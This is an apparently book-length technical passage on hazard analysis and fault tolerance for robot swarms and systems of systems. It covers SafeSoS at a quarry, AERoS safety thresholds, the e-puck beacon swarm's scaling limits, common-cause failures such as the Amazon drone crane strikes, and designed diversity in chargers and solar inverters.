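Both FMEA and STPA require analysts to decide which faults or commands to examine. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) point out that it is hard to know beforehand which of the many features of a system of systems matter for safety. They therefore explored using machine learning to extract possible causes of accidents from simulation models of a military system of systems.

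In the quarry, analysts might begin such a search by simulating thousands of working days, varying the number of haulers, the delay of position reports and the state of the tracks, and recording every near miss. A learning program then searches the records for conditions the near misses share. It might find that they cluster on days with more than eight haulers and reports over two seconds late. This wouldn't prove that the delays contribute to near misses, because late reports could simply be more common on busy days. To find out, the analysts can rerun the same days with the delay removed and everything else unchanged.

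Analysts can also introduce deviations on purpose. They can get a list of deviations from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "late", "more" or "none" to each part of a design and discusses what would follow. Downes (2013), in *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, proposes supporting this discussion with Monte Carlo simulation and using the results to update a model of the probability of each link between cause and effect. The team would still choose the deviations, but would no longer rely on imagination alone to work out their consequences.

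Of the three approaches, simulation is the most likely to reveal the blocked exit, because nobody has to suspect the stopping rule first. But its designers must include a crowd trying to leave and choose to record how long people take to get out. A model that included only a few strolling guests and counted only collisions would make the robots look safe, because stationary robots rarely hit anyone.

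Rare events are also easy to miss. If a hazard occurs in one of every 10,000 simulated evenings, analysts who simulate a thousand evenings have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, they need to simulate about 30,000.

The methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A fault table takes little effort to make and shows which broken units to include in the simulation. The control structure from STPA shows which messages to delay or misdirect. Simulation can then show what happens when several of these problems occur together, and analysts may return to the table or the control structure if a result is unexpected.

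### One quarry at three levels

All of these methods need a description of the group, and a system of systems may not have one, because each manufacturer documents its own machine. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, also covers only functions within a single vehicle. In *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems* (2020), Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat drew on their work at the quarry to develop SafeSoS, a process in which engineers describe the group's structure and behaviour at each of three levels before anyone analyses its hazards.

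The macro level covers the whole site. The engineers list its machines, other vehicles that might drive in, and the people at risk, including visitors and rescue teams who know nothing about the haulers. They note that ice lengthens braking distances and that hot weather brings dust, which degrades sensor data. They also describe the site's states, such as morning start-up, normal operation, emergency stop and recovery.

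At the meso level, which covers interactions between machines, the engineers record which machines communicate directly and which go through a server, what people tell the machines to do, and how one machine's state depends on another's. At the micro level, they describe how a single machine works internally, but only as far as it affects the group, such as how a hauler carries out a remote emergency stop.

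The analysts then apply the guide words at each level, where the same word can point to different hazards. "More" at the macro level may mean more haulers than the site had at the start of the day. "Late" may mean that staff notice an intruder too late or, one level down, that a position report arrives late.

Suppose a visitor walks onto the haulers' route. At the macro level, the site operator takes time to notice. At the meso level, the stop command may arrive late or reach only some of the haulers. At the micro level, each hauler needs time and distance to brake. In an invented example, a hauler travels at 5 metres per second, the operator takes four seconds to notice and the command takes one second to arrive, so the hauler covers 25 metres before it starts to brake. Braking takes another 5 metres on a dry track or 10 on ice, for a total of 30 or 35 metres. Separate tests of the hauler's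 brakes and the radio would leave out the 20 metres it travels before the operator notices.

Ul Muram and colleagues applied HAZOP guide words to the messages in such a quarry. One worksheet entry considers an incorrect mission or path. This could occur if the wheel loader or the site server's manager sends a wrong command and the site management system fails to detect it. One possible consequence is that a hauler enters an area where people are working. The entry shows the method's strength by tracing a hazard through several machines, none of which needs to have a mechanical fault. It also shows a common weakness, because the remedy it recommends, an efficient networking protocol, would still deliver the wrong command. A check that rejects any path through an occupied area would address the cause better. Reviewers of a worksheet should therefore check that each remedy would interrupt the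 chain of events listed beside it.

Baumgart and colleagues also name three kinds of change that can make a hazard analysis out of date. Another site may have different machines, workflows and surroundings. Conditions on the same site vary, as when the weather turns or staff move a loading point. The machines also change, for example through software updates. Any of these changes may require the team to revisit its safety argument, so the record of each hazard should include the conditions the team assumed.

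In a fuller account, *A Structured Safety Analysis Process for Systems-of-Systems (SafeSoS)* (2022), the same three researchers applied five analysis methods, including FMEA and HAZOP, to an industrial transport system at an open-surface mine. They report that the process helped them identify emergent hazards. They developed and tested it on the same kind of site, so their results are better evidence of how it works for quarries than for swarms.

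### From hazards to limits: AERoS

A list of hazards does not yet tell anyone when the group is safe enough. AERoS, the process that Abeywickrama and colleagues explored with the cloakroom swarm, is meant to lead from hazards to measurable limits, and then to evidence that the swarm stays within them. They adapted it from AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on assuring the safety of machine learning in autonomous systems. AMLAS concerns components that learn from a fixed set of examples before release. The adaptation keeps its six-stage structure but makes interaction between robots, rather than learning, the source of complexity. The stages run alongside development, and a team can return to an earlier one when it finds a problem:

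1. **Scope.** The team describes the robots, their surroundings and what the swarm should achieve. From an assessment of hazards, it derives safety requirements for the whole swarm, whatever method will later produce the swarm's behaviour.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into measurable limits and validates them. For the cloakroom, a safety engineer reviewed the limits and the researchers tried all but one of them in simulation.
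3. **Data.** The team specifies what the robots may know and how it will test them. In the cloakroom, a robot can exchange data only within 5 metres and store at most 2 gigabytes. The tests have to cover failures and different environments evenly.
4. **Behaviour.** Designers choose rules for individual robots that should produce the desired group behaviour. They may write these rules by hand, copy them from nature or let a computer evolve them.
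5. **Verification.** The team checks the resulting behaviour against the safety requirements and picks a suitable method for each one. A half-broken wheel is easier to study in a physical test or a simulation than in a formal model, while a formal model suits the question of how long robots stand still.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the behaviour in the real system, records where it expects reality to differ from the tests, and tests again in realistic settings, with a way to shut down the entire swarm.

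At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for one part of the safety argument, and the six parts together form the safety case. AERoS begins with the hazard assessment but does not prescribe any of the three starting points for it. The researchers' diagram shows failures of single robots spreading to nearby robots and becoming a hazard for the swarm, but they admit that the real sequence is much harder to separate into causes and events. A team that followed only this diagram could miss the blocked exit, as it would with FMEA.

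The requirements fall into four classes. Performance requirements mostly limit collisions, and adaptability requirements limit how many robots stand still and for how long. Human-safety requirements concern speed, closeness and demands on people's attention. Environmental requirements define where the swarm must work. For the first three classes, the researchers distinguish faultless operation, degraded operation with a stated share of faulty robots, and the worst case. These are some of the limits:

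| Class | Faultless | Degraded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Fewer than 1 collision a day at over 0.5 m/s | Less than 0.1% more of these collisions | Fewer than 2 a day |
| Adaptability | Fewer than 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery site | Less than 10% more stationary robots | Fewer than 20% stationary |
| Human safety | Fewer than 10 approaches within 2 m of a person in 1,000 seconds, counted over the whole swarm | Less than 10% more encounters with people | Fewer than 20 approaches in 1,000 seconds |

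In the degraded condition, either a tenth of the robots have lost all communication or half have motor faults in half of their wheels. Abeywickrama and colleagues do not label every limit, so the last column is partly inferred from their wording.

Other limits apply whether or not anything has failed. A robot must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of an attendee, and below 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a trained worker. It must weigh less than 3 kilograms and carry less than 2 kilograms. The environmental conditions include a dry, smooth floor, a slope of up to 20 degrees and at most four boxes and robots per square metre.

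### Putting the thresholds to the test

A requirement with a number in it looks testable but can still mean something unintended. The following illustrative calculations are not from AERoS.

The 10% limit on stationary robots is very strict for a small swarm and potentially dangerous for a large one. In a swarm of ten or fewer, it allows none, so a single robot that pauses for too long breaks it. It allows four in a swarm of 50 and 99 in a swarm of 1,000, and all 99 could be standing in front of the same exit.

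The hazard depends on where the robots stand and how many it takes to obstruct people. A better rule might allow no more than two robots to stay within 2 metres of an exit for longer than ten seconds, however large the swarm is. The number allowed should depend on the width of the exit and of a robot. The rule should also count slow or shuffling robots, since a robot that moves a little every nine seconds still blocks a doorway. Robots near the same exit are within radio range of one another, so they could help enforce this rule, which they cannot do for a limit on the whole swarm.

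Limiting a percentage increase causes a different problem, because in smaller swarms it can rule out any increase at all. In the degraded condition, the number of stationary robots may rise by less than 10%. If four robots were already stationary, one more is a rise of 25%. The rule allows one more only when at least 11 are already stationary, and because fewer than 10% of the swarm may be stationary to begin with, that requires a swarm of at least 111. In any smaller swarm, no additional robot may stop, even if half have damaged wheels. Averaging over time would soften this, but the requirement applies at any time.

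The collision limit is harder still to verify. Fewer than one collision a day means none on any given day, and a percentage increase on zero is undefined, so the rule makes sense only for an average rate. For a faultless swarm that averages one high-impact collision every two days, a 0.1% increase would be one extra collision in 2,000 days. If collisions happen independently, a team would need to simulate about 16 million days with the faults, and as many without them, before the difference reached twice its standard error. The worst-case limit of fewer than two collisions a day is much easier to check.

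A limit set as an absolute number can also have a different effect at a different scale. The entire swarm is allowed fewer than ten approaches within 2 metres of a person in 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). If every returned jacket involves one such approach, the robots can return at most nine in that time. Returning jackets to 50 guests would take about an hour and a half, but returning them to 10,000, the largest event in the case study, would take nearly 13 days. The designers would have to let guests collect jackets without a robot nearby, or replace the limit with one per guest or per robot. The second option would permit more approaches in total, so they would need to show that the extra approaches do not create too much risk.

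The speed limit near attendees is different because it applies to each robot separately, so it means the same thing in a swarm of any size and an inspector can test it on one robot. But the robot has to know when an attendee is within 3 metres. One environmental requirement is that people carry devices that reveal their location to the robots, and it is the one the researchers did not try in simulation. If a guest hands in a jacket with the device in its pocket, the limit will not protect that guest unless the robots' cameras and distance sensors can recognise people unaided. The simulated room was also only 4 metres square. Someone standing in the middle is within 3 metres of every point on the floor, so a robot that always moved slowly would pass. A larger room would show whether robots slow down in time as they approach people.

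Even a limit with a sensible number can have the wrong unit. One requirement gives the robots' maximum acceleration as 4 metres per second, which is a speed. The researchers presumably meant metres per second squared, but testers should not have to guess the unit.

The AERoS thresholds can still be useful despite these problems. Abeywickrama and colleagues present them as examples, based on the hazards, the available measurements and what is realistic for these robots. The last criterion explains some of the problems, because a limit the robots can meet may not keep people safe. A designer who uses the list should connect each number to the harm it is meant to prevent and recalculate it for the smallest and largest groups the operator may deploy. The designer should also make clear how long a test would take to detect a violation.

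The researchers acknowledge that AERoS covers interactions between robots but not individual robots that learn, for which they suggest adding AMLAS. They wanted to try the process on other kinds of swarm, such as one that monitors fires in the countryside, and they left ethical and regulatory requirements for later work. They also had not yet provided a worked example of the entire process. This is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to adopt AERoS, because the published thresholds show what the second stage can produce, but not how a failed check in the fifth stage would change them.

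## Working out how many failed units the group can bear

The degraded limits in AERoS are based on a stated share of faulty robots, but someone still has to show that the swarm can tolerate that many. Papers on swarm robotics often skip this step and assert that a swarm is robust because it has many robots and no leader.

The assertion rests on a simple calculation. If each robot fails with probability p, and one working robot is enough for the task, a swarm of N robots fails only when all of them do, which has probability p^N. For ten robots that each fail one time in five, that is about one in ten million. The calculation assumes that one robot is enough and that failed robots don't hinder the others. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, describe a swarm for which neither assumption holds.

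### Ten robots and a beacon

Their swarm consisted of ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled teaching robots, which had to travel together to an infrared beacon. A robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Three rules moved the swarm:

- A robot turns away from anything that gets too close.
- If it has not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the apparent centre of its neighbours, which it recognises by their flashing infrared lamps.
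- A robot in the beacon's light starts turning away from its neighbours at a slightly greater distance than a robot in another's shadow.

The robots in the light are at the front, with most of their neighbours behind them, so keeping a larger distance from those neighbours moves them towards the beacon. The second rule makes the rest follow. In the trials, it took at least five robots to advance this way, and a swarm of ten moved about 12 centimetres a minute.

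The researchers then made robots fail. As in Winfield and Nembrini's radio-linked swarm, a robot without power is just an obstacle, but one that loses only its motors anchors the others. Here it does so because its lamp keeps flashing. Losing only the motors is a partial failure, a fault that leaves a unit active enough to keep influencing the others. The researchers measured its effect in the beacon trials.

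The measure was the time between the failure and the moment when the last robot still travelling with the swarm got clear of the failed one. Bjerknes and Winfield call it self-repair time, although the swarm repairs nothing and simply leaves the broken robot behind. "Escape time" describes it better. They ran each case ten times:

| Failure | Mean escape time |
|---|---|
| Baseline: a failed robot that does not slow the swarm | 328 s |
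| One dead robot | 387 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One partial failure | 879 s |
| Two partial failures | 1,279 s (only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon) |

Compared with the baseline, the swarm took 59 seconds longer with a dead robot and 551 seconds longer with a partly failed one. Runs varied so much that the 59-second delay could be due to chance, but the 551-second delay almost certainly was not. The last figure in the table overstates how well the swarm performed, because it leaves out the four runs in which the swarm broke down completely. Even in the six successful runs, up to three working robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

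The line between a dead robot and a partly failed one is also less clear in practice than in a fault table. In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) ran four real e-pucks until their batteries could no longer turn the wheels. The robots' signal lights stayed on for another 26 to 30 minutes. A flat battery therefore causes a partial failure for about half an hour before it causes total power loss, the most harmless entry in Winfield and Nembrini's table. That half hour is about twice as long as the swarm needed, on average, to escape from a partial failure.

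### Turning failures into a reliability figure

Engineers call a system that needs at least k of its N parts a k-out-of-N system. Bjerknes and Winfield used the standard formula for its reliability:

R = Σ C(N, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)^(N − i), summed from i = k to i = N, where r = e^(−t/M)

R is the probability that the group still works at time t. N is the number of robots, k is the smallest number that must be working, and i takes each value from k to N. C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i robots out of N. Each robot has probability r of still working at time t, which depends on M, the mean time between failures of a single robot. The constant e is about 2.718.

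For M they took eight hours, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots by three manufacturers. They suspected that e-pucks were worse, because of the design of the battery connector, but had no systematic data. After 100 minutes, r is then 0.81. If five working robots out of ten are enough, the reliability of the swarm is about 0.995, but if it needs nine, the reliability is about 0.41. (These two figures are illustrative calculations with the formula.)

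There is a case for setting k at either five or nine. Five is the smallest number of robots that can move towards the beacon. Nine fits the results when motors failed, because the swarm of ten always escaped from one partly failed robot but not always from two. An engineer who removed robots until the behaviour stopped would set k at five and badly overestimate how many failures the swarm can tolerate.

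The lower figure is too low for a mission of 100 minutes, though, because it still counts a robot that the swarm left behind an hour ago. A second failure threatens the swarm if it happens before the swarm has escaped from the first. The chance that no two of the ten robots fail within 15 minutes of each other is roughly two in three, which is still far lower than the phrase "safety in numbers" suggests.

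### Why adding robots can make it worse

More robots provide more spares, but they also provide more candidates for the fault that holds everyone back. Winfield and Nembrini had already explored this with a cruder model, in which a single partial failure stops the swarm for good:

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

The probability that a robot loses only its motors is p₁, and the probability that it fails completely is p₆. With p₁ at 0.001 and p₆ at 0.1, reliability is highest with three or four robots. It falls to about 0.90 with 100 robots, even though only one robot in a thousand has the dangerous fault, the loss of its motors alone. The paper rightly attaches a "clear health warning" to this result, because real swarms often do escape the effects of that fault.

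Bjerknes and Winfield allowed for escape and asked how the time it takes depends on the size of the swarm:

1. A larger swarm moves more slowly. Its speed falls in proportion to 1/√N, according to Bjerknes's earlier analysis of the same swarm.
2. It is also wider. If the robots keep the same spacing, its diameter grows with √N.
3. To leave a failed robot behind, the swarm must travel half its diameter on average. Dividing this distance by the speed gives a time proportional to N.

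Ten robots took 879 seconds, which makes 87.9 seconds per robot, or nearly an hour for a swarm of 40. All that time, further robots may fail, and a larger swarm has more of them. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm can escape as long as 90% of its robots work, and calculated the probability that this holds for the length of one escape. It comes to about 0.97 for 10 robots, 0.89 for 20 and 0.51 for 40. (The decimals are recalculations; the paper's graph gives roughly 0.9 for 20 robots and 0.5 for 40.)

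The turning point comes at about 35 robots, where the share expected to fail during one escape passes 10%. A larger swarm can escape only if fewer robots fail than expected, and this becomes less likely as the swarm grows, because the share that fails stays closer to its average. Tripling the time between failures to 24 hours moves the turning point to about 100 robots. If instead every robot with broken motors also turned off its lamp, the figures for dead robots would apply: an escape time of 387 seconds and a tolerance of two failures in ten. The turning point would then be around 165 robots. On these assumptions, turning off the lamps of stranded robots raises the turning point more than making every robot three times as reliable.

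The model treats every failure as the worst kind, which overstates the danger. It also treats failures as independent, which may greatly understate the danger, because a common cause such as a faulty software update can stop many robots at once. The term e^(−t/M) implies that a robot is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its hundredth. But *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) lists gradual wear of motors and sensors among the most common causes of failure, and robots that entered service on the same day may wear out at around the same time.

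The largest step is from ten robots to forty. Bjerknes and Winfield measured the escape time at only one swarm size, and they acknowledge that the 90% rule may not hold for larger swarms. The rule could be too strict or too lenient. Four broken robots scattered through a swarm of 40 may each hold back only their neighbours, while four close together could form an anchor unlike anything in the trials. The tolerable share can be calculated instead of extrapolated. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes how Kouvaros and Lomuscio did this for the radio-linked swarm by adding faults to a formal model of it.

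### Noticing that a neighbour has failed

Before robots can ignore, repair or remove a broken neighbour, something has to detect the fault. Many systems rely on a heartbeat, a signal that each robot repeats as long as it runs. In one design, robots flash in step like fireflies, and the others can drag away one that stops flashing. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) note in *Bugs with Features* that a heartbeat can miss a robot that keeps broadcasting although it cannot move. A robot with this kind of fault anchored the e-pucks.

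The alternative is to judge a robot from outside, by what it does. Some researchers have robots simulate their neighbours' programs and compare the predicted movements with the real ones. Small errors build up, so the robots must regularly reset the simulation with fresh observations. Shefi and colleagues use a simpler test, which is whether a robot keeps up with the others. A moving robot has trouble seeing this through its camera, because its own motion shifts everything in the picture. They borrowed a solution from locusts, which walk in bursts. Each robot stops now and then, and any movement it sees while standing still belongs to the others. When it sets off again, it avoids neighbours that seemed too slow.

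However, a robot that has paused to look also seems broken to its neighbours. Shefi and colleagues keep the pauses short and add some randomness to how robots respond to a suspect, so that one mistaken judgement does little damage. They report that simulated swarms stayed ordered despite severe faults, meaning that the working robots kept heading in the same direction. The measure excludes the faulty robots, so a high score does not show that a swarm would reach a destination.

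Faults that come and go are harder to detect, because the robot may look healthy by the time anyone checks. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) write in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* that they know of no earlier method for handling these faults in swarms. In their design, each robot receives position data from a leader along two routes through other robots. If the two versions differ by more than chance would explain, the robot switches to the backup route until the fault clears. This worked in formations of 20 robots, with few false alarms. The method requires a stable hierarchy and a fault-free leader, neither of which the beacon swarm had.

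### Repairing, silencing or withdrawing it

Timmis and colleagues tried repairing failed robots with a method based on the granuloma, a cluster of immune cells that forms around an infected cell and walls it off. A robot whose battery is too low to drive calls for help, and nearby robots compare their positions and battery levels. As many as are needed move alongside it and share energy, while the rest treat the cluster as an obstacle and carry on to the beacon.

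In simulations with ten robots, the swarm reached the beacon even when five ran low at once. Two simpler schemes, with one donor or a fixed three, could not get the swarm there once three robots had failed. With a single donor, the helper sometimes gave away so much energy that it failed too. The simulated robots could pass charge to one another, but this remedy works only for an empty battery. A robot with a jammed wheel would receive energy it can't use. For this reason, O'Keeffe (2019), in *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, argued that a swarm must diagnose faults as well as detect them. Oladiran (2019) proposed a system that learns which recovery strategy suits which situation.

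A simpler remedy is to shut the faulty robot down completely, which turns a partial failure into a total one and removes the anchor but leaves the robot in the way. In a 2025 study, O'Keeffe simulated 5, 10 or 20 robots that fetched items across a 10-metre arena while their motors and sensors slowly wore out. When worn robots shut down on the spot and new ones replaced them, the dead robots gradually blocked the 2-metre corridors of one layout, in some cases completely. Even on an open floor they tended to form clusters, because working robots spent time steering round a dead one, which made them more likely to fail beside it. In the cloakroom, the fire officer would consider a robot that shut down in a doorway dangerous, even though it would be safe by the beacon swarm's standards.

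O'Keeffe instead proposes sending a robot back to base for maintenance while it can still drive. A detector compares each robot's speed, turning and power use with the rest of the swarm's. With this detector, early withdrawal raised the median number of items by at least 64% compared with shutting down, in ten of the eleven combinations of layout, method and swarm size that allowed a comparison. The exception was a group of five, which was too small for its navigation method to work properly.

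Those gains partly depend on which policy withdrawal was compared with. The detector flags robots early, which suits withdrawal but means that a shutdown policy loses robots that could still work. Compared with the best possible shutdown policy, with perfect detection, withdrawal mostly performed within a few percent, and outside the group of five it ranged from 16% worse to 50% better. A more dependable advantage of withdrawal is that the operator gets the robots back. It doesn't help when a robot breaks without warning, and the detector could miss wear that affects all the robots equally, because it looks for robots that differ from their neighbours.

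### Whether the scaling result holds up

Timmis and colleagues later reproduced the anchoring effect in simulation. Ten robots reached the beacon in about 600 seconds with no failures, 700 with one and 850 with two, but never reached it with three. That threshold is one failed robot higher than in the physical trials. The study is not a fully independent check, since Bjerknes and Winfield were co-authors.

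The decline with size has less support. Nobody appears to have repeated the beacon experiment with a larger swarm of real robots, so the figure of 40 remains a calculation. O'Keeffe's simulations suggest where the decline applies. On an open floor, where each robot knew its own position and could do the job alone, motor failures in up to 60% of the swarm did not noticeably reduce how much the working robots collected. Another version had corridors, and robots could locate themselves only through a chain of neighbours leading back to base. Motor failures in two robots out of ten then cut the median number of items collected per working robot from four to zero. A larger swarm coped better in this version, as the median stayed at five with twenty robots and the same share of failures.

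This fits Bjerknes and Winfield's own distinction between parallel work, which any robot could finish alone, and team work, which needs several robots to interact. They expected the k-out-of-N model to apply to all team work, but tied the details of their scaling argument to their own algorithm. They also suggested that large self-organising systems in general may be unable to function without something like an immune response. O'Keeffe's results with twenty robots are a reason to doubt that. Dependence between robots makes failures spread, but extra robots can also supply a second route when a chain breaks.

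Faults outside the motors can cause similar trouble. In *Swarm Performance Indicators*, Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) simulated 25 warehouse robots that delivered items strictly in the order requested. Without faults, the robots delivered 39 items in 500 seconds. When two robots could pick up items but not deliver them, every later request had to wait and the total fell to 15. Two robots that could not communicate did not cause a comparable drop, nor did two that always reported being in the delivery area. One robot with the delivery fault caused no loss, so testing with only one faulty robot at a time would have missed the problem.

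Milner and colleagues propose a test any team can copy, which compares the group with m robots broken in a particular way against the same group with m robots removed. With two robots removed, the warehouse still delivered 35 items, so the presence of the broken robots caused about 20 of the 24 lost deliveries, and the loss of their work caused only four. Tests that only remove robots cannot measure the harm done by broken robots that stay in the group. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), for example, treats failed robots as unavailable and contributing nothing further, and does not claim a worst-case guarantee. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) includes a simulated swarm of 65 that had to continue after permanent losses, but those robots organise themselves under a temporary leader, so they are a poor test of a leaderless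 swarm.

For a new swarm, a team can repeat the comparison for each type of fault at two or three group sizes, raising m until the group no longer meets its requirements. If the group has to get away from its broken members, the team should also time the escape at each size. If the escape time grows in proportion to N, as Bjerknes and Winfield predicted, it limits the swarm's size, and the team can estimate that limit from the time between failures. If the escape time does not change with N, their argument for a limit does not apply.

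## Choosing how the units should differ

The reliability formula for the beacon swarm leaves out common-cause failures, in which one shared cause stops several robots at once. Adding more robots of the same kind gives little protection against these failures, so designers deliberately make units differ, in anything from their exact start time to their manufacturer.

### Why identical units fail together

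On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records, Amazon's ground crew scanned the surroundings for obstacles at 06:58 and found none. A construction crew put up the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. The drones' route ran about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane reached about 197 feet. The first drone hit it at 09:49. The second left the delivery centre seven minutes later, at 09:56, and followed much the same route into the crane, according to a separate file on the site.

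Neither file gives a probable cause. In AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*, Amazon says that its own review found no issue with the drones or their technology, and that it will change its procedures. Although a drone that flies into a crane in clear, calm daylight arguably has a shortcoming, the timing supports Amazon's account at least in part, since both drones relied on a scan that was already out of date when they took off.

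*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which makes several units vulnerable to the root cause. In Tolleson, the root cause was probably a crane that nobody had recorded. The coupling factors were the shared route and scan. A different route might have helped, as might a rule that grounds the fleet as soon as one drone disappears, but different motors or a random take-off time would not have.

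Amazon had already lost two drones of the same model, the MK30, to a problem in their shared software. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that both crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024, after a software update made their laser distance sensors more sensitive to rain. The sensors registered rain as the ground, and the drones switched off their propellers more than 200 feet up.

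The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, puts a number on this kind of dependence. Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits a unit's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β (beta) is the fraction of a unit's failures that have a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause stops every unit. If each unit fails during a mission with probability p, the chance that all N units fail is roughly

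βp + ((1 − β)p)^N

The second term shrinks quickly as N grows, but the first does not depend on N, so the chance that all the units fail stays at about βp or above however many there are.

For ten robots that each fail one time in five, the earlier chance of one in ten million that all fail rises to one in a hundred if 5% of the failures have a shared cause. The first few extra robots bring nearly all the benefit: three robots all fail in 1.7% of missions, five in 1.02%, and a thousand in 1%. (These are illustrative calculations.)

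Estimates of β rest largely on judgement. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has a checklist of 37 questions whose answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for the device that makes the decisions, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys published in 1987, gives a β from about 0.1% for the best designs to 30% for the worst. Its heaviest item is operating procedures, at 20% of the worst possible score, compared with 12% for similarity between units, and the crane collisions fit that weighting.

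Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in IEC 61508 look arbitrary and are unexplained. The standard is also meant for industrial systems with a few redundant channels, so its range of β values may be far too low for a swarm. If every robot runs a program with the same error and all of them meet the conditions that trigger it, β could be close to 1 for that error.

The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because a shared cause may not stop every unit. The binomial failure rate model allows for this: shocks arrive at random, and each unit has a certain chance of failing in each one. If a rain shower has a 30% chance of bringing down each drone, a fleet of 100 loses about 30 at once but almost never all of them.

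### What to vary

Designers can vary five things, roughly in order of rising cost:

| What differs | Example | What it can prevent | What the units still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Each charger waits a random number of seconds | A sudden jump when all act at once | The action and its total effect |
| Thresholds | Each solar inverter disconnects at its own frequency | One reading setting off the whole group | The reaction, once the reading passes the last threshold |
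| Behavioural settings | Some robots are cautious and others bold | The whole group making the same poor choice | Program and hardware |
| Software | Two teams write separate navigation programs | One programming error stopping everyone | Specification, sensors and procedures |
| Hardware | Half the drones use radar and half use lasers | One design fault or wear problem stopping everyone | Weather, routes and staff |

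Varying the units reduces how many of them a shared failure disables, but it can also make such failures more frequent. Suppose a fleet of identical robots has a 1% chance per mission of losing every robot to a shared cause. The operator replaces half of them with a different design that has the same 1% risk but no failure causes in common with the first. The chance of losing the whole fleet drops to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least half of it rises to almost 2%.

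Whether mixing two designs helps depends on how many working units the group needs, the k in the k-out-of-N formula. A delivery fleet that can manage with half its drones becomes a hundred times less likely to fail from a shared cause. A swarm that needs nine robots out of ten, as the beacon swarm seemed to, fails from a shared cause twice as often as it would with one design. With five designs, it would fail about five times as often. Before mixing designs, a designer should therefore work out how many units the group can lose.

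### Random timing

Many electric car chargers could start in the same second, for instance when a cheaper night tariff begins, causing a sudden jump in electricity demand even though each charger is working correctly. In Britain, Regulation 11 of *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* requires chargers, by default, to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their charging rate. Each charger picks a new delay every time, to the nearest second. Chargers must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, in case 600 is too short. According to the UK government's guidance for sellers, *Regulations*, the law covers charge points sold for private use at homes and workplaces.

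Imagine 1,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each. Without a delay, they add 7 megawatts at once. Spread over ten minutes, they add about 12 kilowatts a second on average. Random starts are uneven, and in the busiest second six or seven chargers would probably start together, but even that adds less than 1% of the total. After ten minutes the load is 7 megawatts in both cases. The delay gives power stations time to respond, but it does nothing for a local transformer that can carry only 5 megawatts. (The figures are an illustration.)

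The blocked exit in the cloakroom resembles the transformer, because thirty robots that stop for a crowd at slightly different moments still all end up in its way. Random timing works when the danger comes from how suddenly things change. Designers should not apply it to a command that must take effect quickly, such as an emergency stop. It suits the restart afterwards much better.

Under the British rules, the owner or user can override the delay, and it does not apply when something else has already added an equivalent one. Chargers are also exempt while they provide certain response services to the grid, which may require them to act quickly. The rules require the maximum delay to be adjustable remotely over a communications network. This is useful if ten minutes proves too short, but it creates a shared cause of failure, because one mistaken or malicious command could set the delay to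 zero in many chargers.

### Thresholds that do not coincide

The European electricity grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use and falls when they supply less. German rules used to require small generators, including rooftop solar systems, to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was sensible for a single rooftop system, since a grid with too much power doesn't need its output.

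By 2011, Germany had so many rooftop solar systems that their shared shutoff threshold was dangerous. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), solar systems with a capacity of about 9 gigawatts could have shut off at once in sunny weather, while the reserve of the whole connected European grid could make up for only 3. A small surplus of power would have become a large shortage within moments. The shortage might then have lowered the grid's frequency to a second shared threshold at 49.5 Hz, where wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would also have disconnected.

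In its *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), FNN, a German body that writes technical rules for electricity networks, considered two remedies. In the first, an inverter (the device that converts a solar panel's output for the grid) reduces its power gradually as the frequency rises. In the second, it still switches off abruptly, but different inverters do so at different frequencies. FNN estimated that about 315,000 systems needed work, which would take about three years and cost 65 to 175 million euros (roughly 200 to 550 euros per system). Most needed a visit from a technician, because only much larger systems allowed remote changes.

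Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), an ordinance on grid stability, made the work compulsory. If the normal upgrade would have meant replacing the inverter, the ordinance required only a new switch-off frequency. Inverters with coarse settings received one of eight values from 50.30 to 51.00 Hz, and those with finer settings received one of eight from 50.25 to 50.95 Hz. Installers had to spread the values evenly.

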